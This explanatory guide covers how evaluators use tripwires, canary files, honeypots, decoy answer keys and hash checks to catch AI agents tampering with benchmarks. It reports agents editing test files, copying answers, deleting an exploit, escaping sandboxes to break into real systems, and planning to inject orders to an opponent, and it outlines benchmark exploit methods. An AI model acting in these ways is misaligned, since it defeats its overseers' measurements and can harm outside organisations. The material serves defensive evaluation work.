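# Tripwires, Canary Files and Honeypots for Detecting Tampering During AI Evaluations

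## What tampering with an evaluation is, and how a trap reveals it

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers, customers and government testers use the results to compare models and to decide what to trust them with. In older tests, the model answered questions and a program compared its answers with a key. Many newer tests give the model a task, such as fixing a software bug or breaking into a practice server, and tools to do it. A model that uses tools to act in steps, such as running commands and editing files, is called an agent. Tools make a test more realistic but also easier to cheat, because an agent that can run commands can look for the answer key or change the program that marks its work.

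Tampering means any action by the tested model that changes or bypasses the measurement instead of doing the task, whatever the motive. Evaluators can catch some of it with traps, which combine bait with monitoring. The bait is a planted object or opportunity that would help a model that tampers but that an honest run does not need, such as a false password in a settings file. The monitoring records any contact with the bait. In this example, it could be a program that raises an alarm when somebody logs in with that password. Security engineers have used such devices against human intruders for more than thirty years, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

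The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, uses "cheating" to mean nearly the same thing as tampering. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the centre in late 2025, defined it as exploiting a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built it, so that the model's solution ruins the measurement. Their definition covers only solutions, while tampering also includes failed attempts, which leave the score correct but from which the evaluator can still learn something about the model. CAISI's *Background* to the same work sets aside whether the model broke a written rule or should have known better, since an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way.

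### One evaluation from task to score

SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, is a useful example. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real fault that programmers have since fixed in an open-source software library. The harness, which is the software that runs the test, opens a sandbox (a restricted computer environment) containing a copy of the library with the fault still in it, and gives the agent the fault report. The agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, while the harness carries out each action, returns the output and keeps a transcript. Once the agent submits its repair, the grader loads it into a container (a sealed-off environment on a larger machine), restores the official test files to their original state, runs the tests and turns the results into a score.

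An agent can interfere at many points in this sequence. The sandbox may already hold the answer, in the library's version history or in a file that somebody forgot to delete. Agents also often need to download software packages, and the same connection can let them reach the repaired version of the library. An agent with write access can change the files the grader relies on. It may also be able to affect the test results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that SWE-bench accepts results from inside a container that the agent's own submission can influence. An agent can also tamper with the record of the run. The same paper cites a case, documented by Anthropic, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model ran an exploit and then deleted it.

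### What evaluators have found

CAISI searched its old transcripts with an AI reviewing tool and sorted the results into two categories. "Solution contamination" is when the agent obtains information that gives the answer away, and "grader gaming" is when the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task.

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the solver must recover a secret string called a flag. It offered many chances for contamination because people had posted walkthroughs of the puzzles online. OpenAI's GPT-5 used walkthroughs to solve puzzles three times, and its older o3 did so once. CAISI also learned that agents had found a Cybench answer accidentally left in a settings file. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code it had to repair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 looked at later entries in the version history, though CAISI found no case in which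 it read the fix.

CAISI had set no traps in these runs. The last column of the table gives what a trap could have recorded.

| What agents did | Benchmark | Successful share of logs (lower bound) | Could a trap have recorded it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up flags or walkthroughs online | Cybench | 0.3% | Yes, with an alarm on connections to sites that hold answers |
| Read newer versions of the code | SWE-bench Verified | 0.1% | Yes, in the same way |
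| Disabled a check in the code to pass the tests | SWE-bench Verified | 0.2% | Hardly: honest repairs edit the same files |
| Crashed the target server instead of using the named flaw | CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | 4.8% | Not with bait: honest runs attack the same server |
| Edited the test files | SWE-bench Verified | None succeeded | Yes, by comparing the files with a trusted copy |
| Guessed at flags | Cybench | None succeeded | No: a guess touches nothing |

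Bait would have missed the most common successful cheat in the table. A trap detects contact with a particular object, so it misses an agent that cheats by misusing only the objects an honest agent would also use.

These small percentages are lower bounds. They come from models of 2024 and 2025, and they leave out failed attempts, which were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing had tried it on at least one puzzle. Five models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, and the edits stayed out of the scores only because the grader restores those files. A loophole that suits a model can have a large effect on its score. Wang and colleagues describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the version history, which accounts for about twenty points of that score.

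To find out how badly benchmarks could be exploited, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to audit them. BenchJack maps the places where the grader handles material that the tested agent controls, scans them for known kinds of flaw, and then builds a working exploit, using only information and actions that a model would have in a real run. It found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of the ten, its exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks.

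The flaws fall into eight classes, most of which match a point of interference in the SWE-bench run above:

- poor separation between the agent and the grader
- answers that ship with the task
- graders that execute the agent's output as code
- AI judges that text hidden in the work can sway
- weak string matching
- gaps in the scoring logic
- trust in results that the agent can influence
- needless permissions

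Poor separation and misplaced trust did the most damage, because one such flaw usually opens every task in the benchmark at once.

Some of the 219 flaws only make an attack easier and would achieve nothing alone. More importantly, a purpose-built auditor shows what is possible, whereas CAISI's fractions of a percent are closer to how often those models cheated when nobody had asked them to.

Wang and colleagues argue that designers should find and close a benchmark's holes before any model runs, because monitoring works only after a hack has happened and existing detectors are unreliable. This counts against relying on traps. They have good evidence that their approach works on benchmarks with a sound design. On four of them, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to under 10%. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack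 found new exploits after the repair. Those benchmarks need a redesign, and until then evaluators who still want to use them have little choice but to monitor the runs. The detectors that Wang and colleagues call unreliable are also mostly AI models that judge transcripts. An alarm on a file that no honest run opens goes off without such a judgement, though somebody still has to interpret it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models without direct internet access on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks from the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models reached the internet anyway, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took test solutions from a production database. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), names the attempt to look up solutions as a primary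 driver of the incident. Most of the agents already had the right flag by cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the grader also checked how a solver had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not raise those agents' scores.

In *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, Doan and Anderson quote Jingxuan He, one of ExploitGym's makers, who had seen earlier models cheat on the benchmark, but only within the sandbox and the supplied code. The Berkeley group had expected shortcuts and built in a way to detect them. The timing of OpenAI's alarm matters more for the design of traps. Agents had regained internet access by July 8, but the alert that led OpenAI to the activity, about unusual use of credentials, did not come until July 19. One team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the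 leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 never learned of its significance.

### The devices and where they come from

People use the words for these devices in slightly different ways. The most recent official definition comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that advises operators of power, water and other essential systems on computer security. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, CISA's September 2026 guide, *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*, defines a decoy as an asset that appears to be a legitimate system, account or piece of data but serves to distract intruders, detect them or gather intelligence on them.

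A honeytoken is a decoy in the form of data. CISA's definition covers fake records, credentials and files "with no legitimate business use" that defenders plant to detect unauthorised access (Starks, 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*). A canary file, which CISA classes as a honeytoken, is a planted file with monitoring that records anyone opening, copying or altering it. A separate name is useful for evaluations because a canary file can raise an alarm as soon as somebody reads it, whereas a false credential raises one when somebody uses it, possibly on another machine.

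A honeypot is a whole planted system or service. CISA rates honeypots medium to high in complexity and honeytokens low, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*. AI researchers also use the word for planted situations, such as an apparently unguarded chance for an agent to edit its own score.

CISA uses "tripwire" only for decoys with an alarm attached, according to *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026). In evaluations the term has to be broader, since the alarm may guard something real. There, a tripwire is any condition that sets off an alarm, such as a change to the genuine test files or a login with a decoy password.

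That wider sense is close to the history of the word. In 1992 Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released Tripwire, a free program that told administrators of Unix computers when files had changed. Kim and Spafford (1993) explain in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* that the program computes a short fingerprint from the contents of each file and stores it in a database. Later it computes the fingerprints again and reports every difference, along with any files that have been added or deleted. The fingerprint has to be long enough that nobody can alter a file and still match it. Finding a match for one system program's 16-bit fingerprint took 0.42 seconds on an ordinary workstation of the day, while 130 workstations searched for several weeks without finding a match for a 128-bit one. The database also needs protection, because an intruder who can rewrite it can defeat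 the scheme.

A program that compares files, processes or scores with a trusted record in this way is an integrity monitor, and it needs no bait. But Kim and Spafford also suggested using "trap files", a kind of canary file, to catch snoopers, since opening one changes the access time that the system records for it. They give this as the original reason for naming their program Tripwire.

The term "honeytoken" came a decade later. In February 2003 Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded a message by Augusto Paes de Barros from a mailing list on intrusion detection to one on honeypots, and recommended the idea. Lance Spitzner developed it that July in a paper for Symantec (2003), where he credited Paes de Barros with the term and acknowledged that the practice is far older. Mapmakers, for example, are said to have drawn in fictitious towns to catch competitors who copied their maps. The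 paper's best-known example is a hospital database with a bogus patient called John F. Kennedy. Hundreds of staff have some right to use the database, and it is hard to work out who may see which of perhaps millions of records. Nobody has a reason to open the record of a patient who does not exist, so the hospital can watch that one record instead of working out who may see each of the others.

A canary string, which is easily confused with a canary file, is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its published files. Developers can use it to filter the benchmark out of their training data, and anyone can later check whether a model can reproduce it, which would suggest that the model saw the benchmark in training. Unlike a canary file, the string concerns what happened before the test rather than what the agent does during it. CAISI similarly distinguishes contamination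 of training data from contamination at evaluation time, and points out that an agent can look up the answers to a benchmark published after its training ended. A check for the canary string would find nothing in that case.

### From contact to evidence

All these decoys rely on the inference that if honest work never requires an object, contact with it suggests the work was not honest. The more often honest runs touch the object anyway, the weaker this evidence is.

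Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Once contact has occurred, the odds that the run involved tampering equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

P(contact | tampering) / P(contact | honest run)

The upper term is the trap's detection rate and the lower one is its false alarm rate. Suppose that one run in 100 involves tampering, that half of those runs touch the bait, and that one honest run in 1,000 also does. In 10,000 runs, 50 tampering runs and about 10 honest ones will set off the alarm, so five alarms in six are real. If one honest run in 20 touches the bait instead, there will be 495 false alarms and the same 50 real ones, which makes the trap close to useless. The share of false alarms also rises when tampering is rarer. CAISI caught agents benefiting from newer code on SWE-bench Verified in 0.1% of logs. If tampering were that rare, 10,000 runs would produce about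 5 real alarms and 10 false ones, even if only one honest run in 1,000 touched the bait.

So "no honest use" has to be close to literally true, which is harder to arrange for agents than for hospital staff because exploring is part of an agent's job. An agent that searches a directory for a function name may open every file in it, including the canary. In a flag-hunting puzzle, searching unlikely places in the system is the task itself. Spitzner's paper for Symantec noted that a confused employee might open the wrong document, and recommended using other evidence to settle intent. Bait that requires a further deliberate step gives stronger evidence, because a broad search can open a file that contains a false password, but logging in with that password is hard to do by accident.

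The task's instructions also help define what counts as honest work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes an old CVE-Bench prompt that forbade agents to look up more details about the flaw they were attacking. CAISI nevertheless thought it reasonable for agents to download the software's source code and study it, as a human researcher would. An alarm on such downloads would have flagged legitimate work. CAISI rewrote the rules, and its transcript reviewers then raised fewer false positives.

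An untriggered trap is weaker evidence than a triggered one. It suggests that the agent did not tamper only to the extent that the trap would have caught tampering, and an intruder can recognise bait. Infosecurity Magazine reports an experiment in which the security company Sysdig planted a file instructing any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker that Sysdig tracked repeated the marker, but a human attacker opened the file twice, saw what it was and left it alone.

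### Two purposes that call for different bait

An evaluator may set a trap to protect a score, or to find out how prone a model is to tamper. CAISI's *Background* separates the validity of a score from a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions, which has consequences for real use. Computer security has a similar division. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, distinguished production honeypots, which help to protect an organisation, from research honeypots, which gather information. CISA's guide likewise separates exposing intruders from drawing them into a controlled environment to study them. Zorz notes that the guide treats the second as a later step, for teams with isolated systems and skilled staff.

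When a trap is meant to protect a score, the bait should not change the task. It should be near the real routes to the answer, where a tampering agent would look, but an honest agent should be able to finish without noticing it. Conspicuous bait might distract honest agents, or tempt some into tampering they would not otherwise have tried, and either would damage the score. False alarms also undermine the score, because each one casts doubt on a good result.

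Measuring the tendency to tamper requires nearly the opposite, an opportunity that is easy to find and worth taking. Every model must get the same one, or the rates cannot be compared. The task itself can serve as the bait. CAISI's *Background* mentions researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, on which some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. Because these tasks have no honest solution, a pass indicates cheating. It does not measure how well the model can program, and the cheating rate on impossible tasks is not an estimate of the rate on ordinary ones.

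An evaluation can shift from one purpose to the other without anyone planning it. OpenAI was trying to measure hacking skill with the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Before the July incident, none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of them, and some tasks may have no known solution. On the improvised message board that agents used to coordinate the break-in, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

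## Choosing where to put bait and making it

Choosing where to put bait comes late in setting a trap. MeriTalk describes the worked example in CISA's guide, in which a water company lists its equipment, reviews its defences and monitoring, looks for attack methods it could not detect, and only then decides where decoys would help. Evaluators can follow much the same order by writing down what the task permits, listing what the agent can reach, and then deciding for each weak point whether to close it, watch it or replace it with harmless bait.

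### What the task permits and what the agent can reach

The list of permissions comes first because it defines what the agent may touch in an honest run. It should name the files the agent may read, the files it may change, the network addresses it may contact, the credentials it may use and the outside information it may look up.

Such a list can easily have gaps. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted bait in text-based games, including Wordle, in which the player has a few attempts to guess a five-letter word. Their instructions gave the agent access to the user's files, said that looking through them would not use up a turn, and put no file off limits. Yet their software counted opening the file with the secret word as a hack. Roth and colleagues left this gap on purpose, because real instructions are ambiguous too. The gap would be a nuisance for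 somebody who only wants to know whether a Wordle score is genuine, since an agent could open the file without breaking any stated rule.

Listing what the agent can reach is harder, and mistakes have had serious results. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* attributes this to a configuration error at Irregular, a partner company. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed a model could have got online, but later found that it had missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth break-in.

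A sandbox can also reveal a lot about the people who run it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some research activities, despite the institute's precautions.

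Evaluators should list what the agent can reach by testing from inside the sandbox, rather than relying on the plans for it. A script or another agent with the same permissions as the tested agent can try to read and write every path, open network connections and print the environment variables (settings that programs pass to one another, which often include passwords). Anything it can reach that the task does not permit is a weak point.

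### Closing, watching or baiting

Evaluators should simply close most weak points. Hamin and Edelman list the usual repairs: deleting version histories and stray files that contain answers, stopping the agent from editing anything the grader uses, patching bugs that allow an unintended solution, and adding hidden checks, such as tests with different values from those the agent can see.

But closing a route sometimes takes away something that honest agents need. On CAISI's hacking tests, agents used the internet to install packages, read documentation and consult FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers that helps with cryptography puzzles. CAISI is now moving its programming tests fully offline, but agents on hacking tests can still install packages and visit approved sites, and CAISI plans to keep monitoring what they try to reach. Monitoring suits a route like this, which honest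 agents need but others can abuse. Evaluators can save bait for routes that they have already closed and that no honest agent needs, if an attempt to use one would still be worth knowing about.

For a programming test like the SWE-bench run described earlier, the decisions might look like this:

| Weak point | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version history that includes the later repair | Close: delete the later entries | Honest repairs do not need them |
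| Test files in the agent's copy of the library | Close and watch: grade with a trusted copy, record changes | Honest agents run these tests and may add to them |
| Connection for installing packages | Watch: allow one package server, block newer versions of the library, record requests | Honest agents need packages |
| Old settings file that contains the answer | Close and bait: delete the answer, plant a false one | No honest run needs the file |
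| Results file that the agent can overwrite | Close and bait: compute the score on another machine, leave a decoy file | Honest agents have no reason to write results |

In the last two rows, the evaluator fixes the real vulnerability before adding the decoy. This repair is needed because a tampering agent may not go for the bait first. Suppose agents tamper in 20 of 1,000 runs and choose at random between a real answer file and a decoy. The trap records about ten of these runs. The rest go into the results with undeserved scores and appear to have passed a check for tampering. Roth and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which assumes an environment without bugs of its own.

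An agent can also do damage through a real hole. The essay *Honeypots for AI Agents* says that by the time a decoy raises its alarm, the agent has already misbehaved. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Crystal Morin of Sysdig, who similarly says that a distraction is not containment. After its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists what was missing: explicit boundaries in the prompt, a procedure for checking that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run.

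Testing whether a model is willing to tamper sometimes requires leaving a security flaw open. Siren, an evaluation that Anthropic published in November 2026, gives Claude models routine tasks in 26 sandboxes, each with a misconfiguration or an easily found flaw, and places something useful outside. An agent that gets out arrives in a second sandbox with no connection to the real world, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). The way out of the inner sandbox is bait, but the outer sandbox still has to be as secure as any other.

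### False credentials

A typical false credential is a password or access key in a place where an engineer might have left one. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser suggests putting a fake key in a backup file next to the genuine credentials, or in an unused settings variable. In an evaluation, the credential should appear to open something that would help the model score higher, such as a database of reference solutions.

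A monitor can record when the agent reads the file, when a program loads the credential, and when somebody tries to log in with it. Reading is weak evidence because a broad search can open the file by accident. Loading is a little stronger, but some command-line tools load a default credential automatically, so the bait should never be the default.

A login attempt shows that the agent tried to use access nobody had given it, though it may have misjudged its permissions. Clubic describes a typical case from Siren in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that its task allows this.

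Ready-made honeytokens need some adapting for AI evaluations. One popular kind is a fake key for Amazon's cloud from Canarytokens, a free service run by the security company Thinkst. The service sends an alert when somebody tries the key against Amazon, but Zeltser warns that the alert can take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive, and a short run could be over by then. In a sandbox with no internet connection, the attempt would never reach Amazon, and the evaluator might mistake the silence for good behaviour. Snare, a newer tool for catching AI agents, is faster because it sends its alert when a program loads the key, before any request goes to Amazon, according to *Honeypots for AI Agents*. The evaluator would still have to check that the alert can get out of a sealed sandbox.

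Another option is a small decoy service inside the sandbox that records and refuses every login attempt. A service that accepted logins would show what the agent does next, but somebody would have to build a convincing account behind it.

### Decoy grader and configuration files

A decoy grader might be a script called `score.py` or a settings file with a line for the pass mark, while the real grader runs on another machine and uses neither. Monitors should record reading the decoy separately from changing it, because honest agents often read any test code they can find to learn what format the grader expects, which is good practice in ordinary programming.

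Some changes to a decoy file are innocent. A tool that reformats every file in a project will alter the decoy's spacing, and a search-and-replace may change a name in it. Lowering the decoy's pass mark from 80 to 0 is much harder to explain. The alarm should therefore depend on the lines that matter, such as the pass mark, and the evaluator should keep the altered text.

An agent that lowers a decoy pass mark and sees no effect may realize the setting is a decoy. One remedy is to offer a practice score that responds to the decoy settings, while the real grader ignores them.

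Some configuration files are tempting because of what they reveal. In their two-player games, Roth and colleagues planted a file containing both players' instructions, made it look accidentally exposed, and counted any reading of it as a hack. In one game, two players with secret instructions split two dollars. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the file, learned that its opponent needed only $0.50 for bus fare, and decided to offer exactly that. The offer is better evidence than the reading, because an agent could have come across the file while looking for summaries of earlier matches, which the game's instructions said might be in the same part of the file system. The easiest layout put the file right beside the summaries, but the default layout put it in a separate folder, which makes an accident less likely.

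Decoys can also go in the list of tools that an agent may call. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that uses fake tools with names such as `admin_shell` and `system_key_dump`. The detector reports 95% confidence when a decoy's name appears in the input text and 100% when the agent calls the decoy. The 95% figure may be reasonable for catching malicious text that outsiders feed to an agent. It would be far too high when an agent under evaluation mentions a decoy in its own reasoning, because a careful agent may go through all its tools before choosing one.

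### Paths left writable

This kind of bait is a file or folder that should be read-only but that the agent can write to, such as the folder from which the grader appears to collect results. The grader actually uses a protected copy. An access log can record when the agent wrote to it and with which command, and a hash check can show that the contents changed.

Honest runs can write to unexpected places. Test programs save reports, compilers leave temporary files, and Python often stores compiled code near the source file. An agent may also create an empty file to check whether it has write access, then delete it. Before using a path as bait, the evaluator should run the task's own tools on a reference solution and confirm that none of them writes there. Once that is confirmed, an empty file at that path shows only that the agent tested its permissions. An agent that writes "passed" beside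 a test it never ran is unlikely to have done so by accident.

Roth and colleagues built a version in which whatever the agent writes to a certain file appears in front of its opponent on every turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro found this file in the two-dollar game and planned to write an order there that would make the opponent accept any offer, even one of nothing. It is very unlikely to have mistaken the file for a notebook, because a description explained what the file did and the agent already had a scratchpad. Giving agents a proper place to write is an easy way to remove one innocent reason for touching the bait. But the bait in this game does reach the opponent, so a successful write spoils the result of the match. This makes the bait acceptable for measuring the tendency to tamper but useless for protecting a score.

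### False answer keys

A decoy answer key looks like something the benchmark's makers forgot to delete, such as a file called `expected_answers.json` among the test data. Roth and colleagues planted correct answers and raised an alarm when the agent opened the file. An advantage of planting wrong answers is that copying them doesn't raise the agent's score. They also appear in the submitted work, so the evaluator can detect copying even if the access log fails, and can disregard an agent that only opened the file during a broad search.

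An honest agent might mistake the planted answer key for legitimate reference data and replace its own right answers with the key's wrong ones, so the task should give no reason to trust the file. An agent that checks the key against its own work may also notice the errors and stop copying.

Honest solvers make mistakes too, and will sometimes give a planted answer by chance. Suppose that ten items carry a planted wrong answer, and that an honest solver gives that particular wrong answer 5% of the time. If the items are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *k* matches in an honest run:

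P(*k* matches) = C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10 − *k*)

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from ten. Adding up the terms from each threshold upwards gives:

| Matches | Chance in an honest run | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 40.1% | 2 runs in 5 |
| 2 or more | 8.6% | 1 run in 12 |
| 3 or more | 1.15% | 1 run in 87 |
| 4 or more | 0.10% | 1 run in 1,000 |
| 5 or more | 0.006% | 1 run in 16,000 |

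Setting the alarm at four matches is reasonable here. At three, it would go off in more than 1% of honest runs, which is too often if tampering is rare. The drawback is that an agent that copies only three answers will usually go undetected.

Evaluators have to measure the 5% rate in runs with no key in the sandbox, preferably with the tested model, because models differ in the mistakes they make. Finding rarer mistakes is worth some effort. If the chance of an honest match is 1% per item, three or more matches occur in only about 1 honest run in 9,000, so the alarm can go off at three. At 10%, which is plausible for multiple-choice questions with few wrong options, four or more matches occur in 1 honest run in 78. But an answer so odd that nobody would give it may reveal that the key is false.

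The formula assumes that a match on one item does not make a match on another more likely. That assumption fails when a single misunderstanding leads to several of the planted answers. Suppose the agent misreads the units in 2% of honest runs, and in those runs has a 50% chance of giving the planted answer on each item. In the other 98% it matches slightly less often than before, so the average is still 5%. About 1 honest run in 60 now has four or more matches. If all ten items matched together or not at all, it would be 1 in 20. The planted answers should therefore come from unrelated mistakes. The evaluator can check this by counting how often they occur together in runs without the key.

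### Making bait convincing, harmless and traceable

The same design rules apply to all four kinds of bait. The bait should have no legitimate use, look plausible in its setting, turn up during ordinary work, do no harm if an agent uses it, and be unique to one run. One of CISA's tests for a good tripwire, as Zorz lists them, is that somebody has decided beforehand what to do when it goes off.

Whether bait looks plausible depends mostly on what surrounds it. MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, uses the term "pocket litter" for the documents, accounts and browsing history that make a decoy network look inhabited. An answer file in an otherwise empty folder needs similar material around it, such as old logs and half-finished scripts. Building these settings takes time, but a system called AutoHoney generates honeypots automatically. Off-the-shelf bait may be recognisable whatever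 surrounds it. Zeltser notes that researchers have catalogued the fingerprints of tokens from Thinkst's free service.

Roth and colleagues hid their bait, the Wordle answer, at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times at each level. At the easiest level, the instructions told the agent exactly where the file was. At the hardest, the answer was encrypted in a crowded set of folders, with the decryption key in a different folder. Three models took the bait less often as it became harder to reach. Two others, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, took it every time at the easiest level and never at any other. Their results at the harder levels are poor evidence of honesty, since they may never have looked for the answer. The easiest level is also only weak evidence against them, because the instructions had given the file's location.

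Security engineers leave breadcrumbs to lead intruders to a decoy. These are small clues, such as a mention in a document or a saved connection. With AI agents, a clue can easily become an invitation. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) presents a decoy web server that greets visiting agents and offers to help them reach their objectives. In the company's tests on its own practice networks, agents fell for its decoys every time. A network defender does not care why an intruder responds to a decoy, but in an evaluation such bait would mainly measure how readily a model accepts help. A breadcrumb for an evaluation can mention that old results are in the archive folder, but should not suggest using them.

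Making bait harmless mostly means ensuring that it gives no access to anything real. CISA warns that attackers must not be able to use a decoy to reach real systems or privileges, and the same applies to a decoy account in a sandbox.

To make bait unique, evaluators can use a keyed hash, usually the kind called HMAC. This function turns a secret key and a message into a string that looks random and that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. For each piece of bait, the evaluator computes:

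token = first 16 hexadecimal characters of HMAC(secret key, run number | location)

The token then becomes the decoy password, part of a decoy web address or the number of a fictitious record. Because the same inputs always produce the same token, an evaluator who finds a token somewhere unexpected can recompute the tokens for every run and location until one matches. Without the dividing mark in the formula, run 1 at location 12 and run 11 at location 2 would both give the message "112". With an ordinary hash and no secret key, an agent that guessed the scheme could work out which strings in its sandbox were bait.

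Sixteen characters are enough to keep tokens unique. With five pieces of bait in each of 10,000 runs, the chance that any two tokens match is less than one in ten billion. With eight characters, it would be about one in four.

Giving each run its own decoy password lets evaluators trace a leaked password to the run it came from. If the password from run 412 appears in a login attempt during run 977, something must connect the two runs, perhaps a folder that the harness failed to clear, or messages between agents like those that OpenAI's models exchanged during the July break-in. If a model released a year later can recite the password, the transcripts have probably got into its training data. Reusing one password in every run would make these cases impossible to tell apart and would give later models a string to recognise.

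A keyed hash can also pick the wrong answers for a decoy answer key. If each of ten items has three suitable wrong answers, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible answer keys. With a few hundred runs, ten copied answers are nearly always enough to identify the run they came from. Four copied answers fit one answer key in 81, which would leave several candidate runs.

The secret key and the list of bait locations must stay outside the sandbox. CISA likewise advises keeping records of decoys outside the network where the decoys are, in case an intruder gets in.

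### Wording the task rules

Contact with bait is much easier to interpret if the agent was told beforehand that such an act was forbidden. But a rule such as "do not open `expected_answers.json`" gives away where the answers are. A better rule names the kind of act: "Work out the answers yourself from the question files. Do not use solutions from any other source, use credentials you were not given, or change anything outside the work folder." This covers all four kinds of bait without mentioning any of them.

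CAISI's revised rules for CVE-Bench follow this approach. They let agents study the target's source code but explicitly forbid looking up information about the flaw itself, such as detailed analyses or exploit code. They also drop the old prompt's warning that evaluators would monitor the agent's actions, which could have made an agent look for traps. Unenforced rules disadvantage the agents that obey them. Hamin and Edelman recommend stating "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce".

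Rules should also give the agent an honest option when it gets stuck. In one version of Siren, Anthropic added six rules, including one that required the agent to stop and report if the task needed access it had not been given. Clubic reports that models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when they were given the rules and a description of the sandbox.

If the instructions don't mention the bait, contact shows how the model judges an unclear situation. This is useful because many real instructions are just as vague, but the evaluator cannot conclude that the model broke a rule. After an explicit prohibition, contact shows that the model violated its instructions, provided that the rule clearly covered the act. However, avoiding the bait then shows less about how the model would behave without a prohibition.

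Roth and colleagues tried three wordings of the instructions on five models. The first gave only the aim of winning, the second added that the agent must follow the rules of the game, and the third forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. Hack rates fell with each stricter wording in all five models but did not reach zero. The remaining hacks don't clearly show disobedience, because the rules of Wordle do not mention reading files, so an agent could follow them exactly and still open the answer. Even the strictest wording left the agent to decide whether reading files it had been given access to counted as a hack. A rule against using any file that contains the answer would have removed this ambiguity.

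Traps can be necessary even when a task's rules are clear. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes hacking tests by AISI in which every task had clear rules and a defined path to the solution. All five models tried to get around the rules through shortcuts, workarounds or acts the instructions explicitly prohibited.

The rest of the prompt also matters. Some of Siren's prompts urge the agent to search thoroughly or stress that the work is urgent, but Anthropic excluded any phrase that would authorise leaving the sandbox. The phrases about searching and permissions may still have drawn agents outside, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*, a Japanese report on the evaluation. An agent told to look everywhere has a fair excuse for leaving the sandbox. Pressure had less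 effect in Roth and colleagues' games, where threatening to replace the model if it lost made little difference overall, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under the harsher wordings.

An evaluator who wants to protect a score should prohibit tampering outright, since this prevents some of it and makes alarms easier to interpret. To measure a model's tendency to tamper, it is better to run the same bait with and without the prohibition. If the model touches the bait in 30 runs out of 100 when the instructions don't mention tampering, and in 3 out of 100 when they clearly prohibit it, the model would probably have complied in most of those 30 runs if told not to tamper. The two rates alone cannot rule out that the prohibition reduced contact by making the model suspect a test.

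## Monitoring files, graders and scores for changes

Evaluators also need to monitor the real test files, the grader and the score, because an agent may ignore the bait. They can compare file hashes, log access to files, record processes and network traffic, and compute a second score with a clean copy of the grader.

### Hashes against a trusted baseline

Evaluators can detect changes to files by comparing each file's cryptographic hash (such as SHA-256) after a run with a baseline stored outside the sandbox. Kim and Spafford's Tripwire program did the same with older fingerprints. The check takes little compute and is almost never wrong, but it doesn't show who changed a file, when or why. It also can't detect whether a model read an answer key, because reading a file doesn't change its contents.

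Monitoring has to cover more files than the grader. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, compares the hash of its grader program with that of the published release. It also checks for altered system packages, Git settings that disguise edits, and a results file that exists before grading has begun. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that runs sandboxes for training agents, reports that an earlier agent bypassed the tests with `conftest.py`, a settings file that the Python testing program pytest loads automatically. Checking only the hashes of the test files would not have revealed the bypass, because they would still have matched.

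Some tampering changes no file outside the agent's own work. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing programming benchmarks, looks for submissions that replace the functions that compare results with the expected answers. They do this in memory while the tests run, so the grader's file on disk doesn't change.

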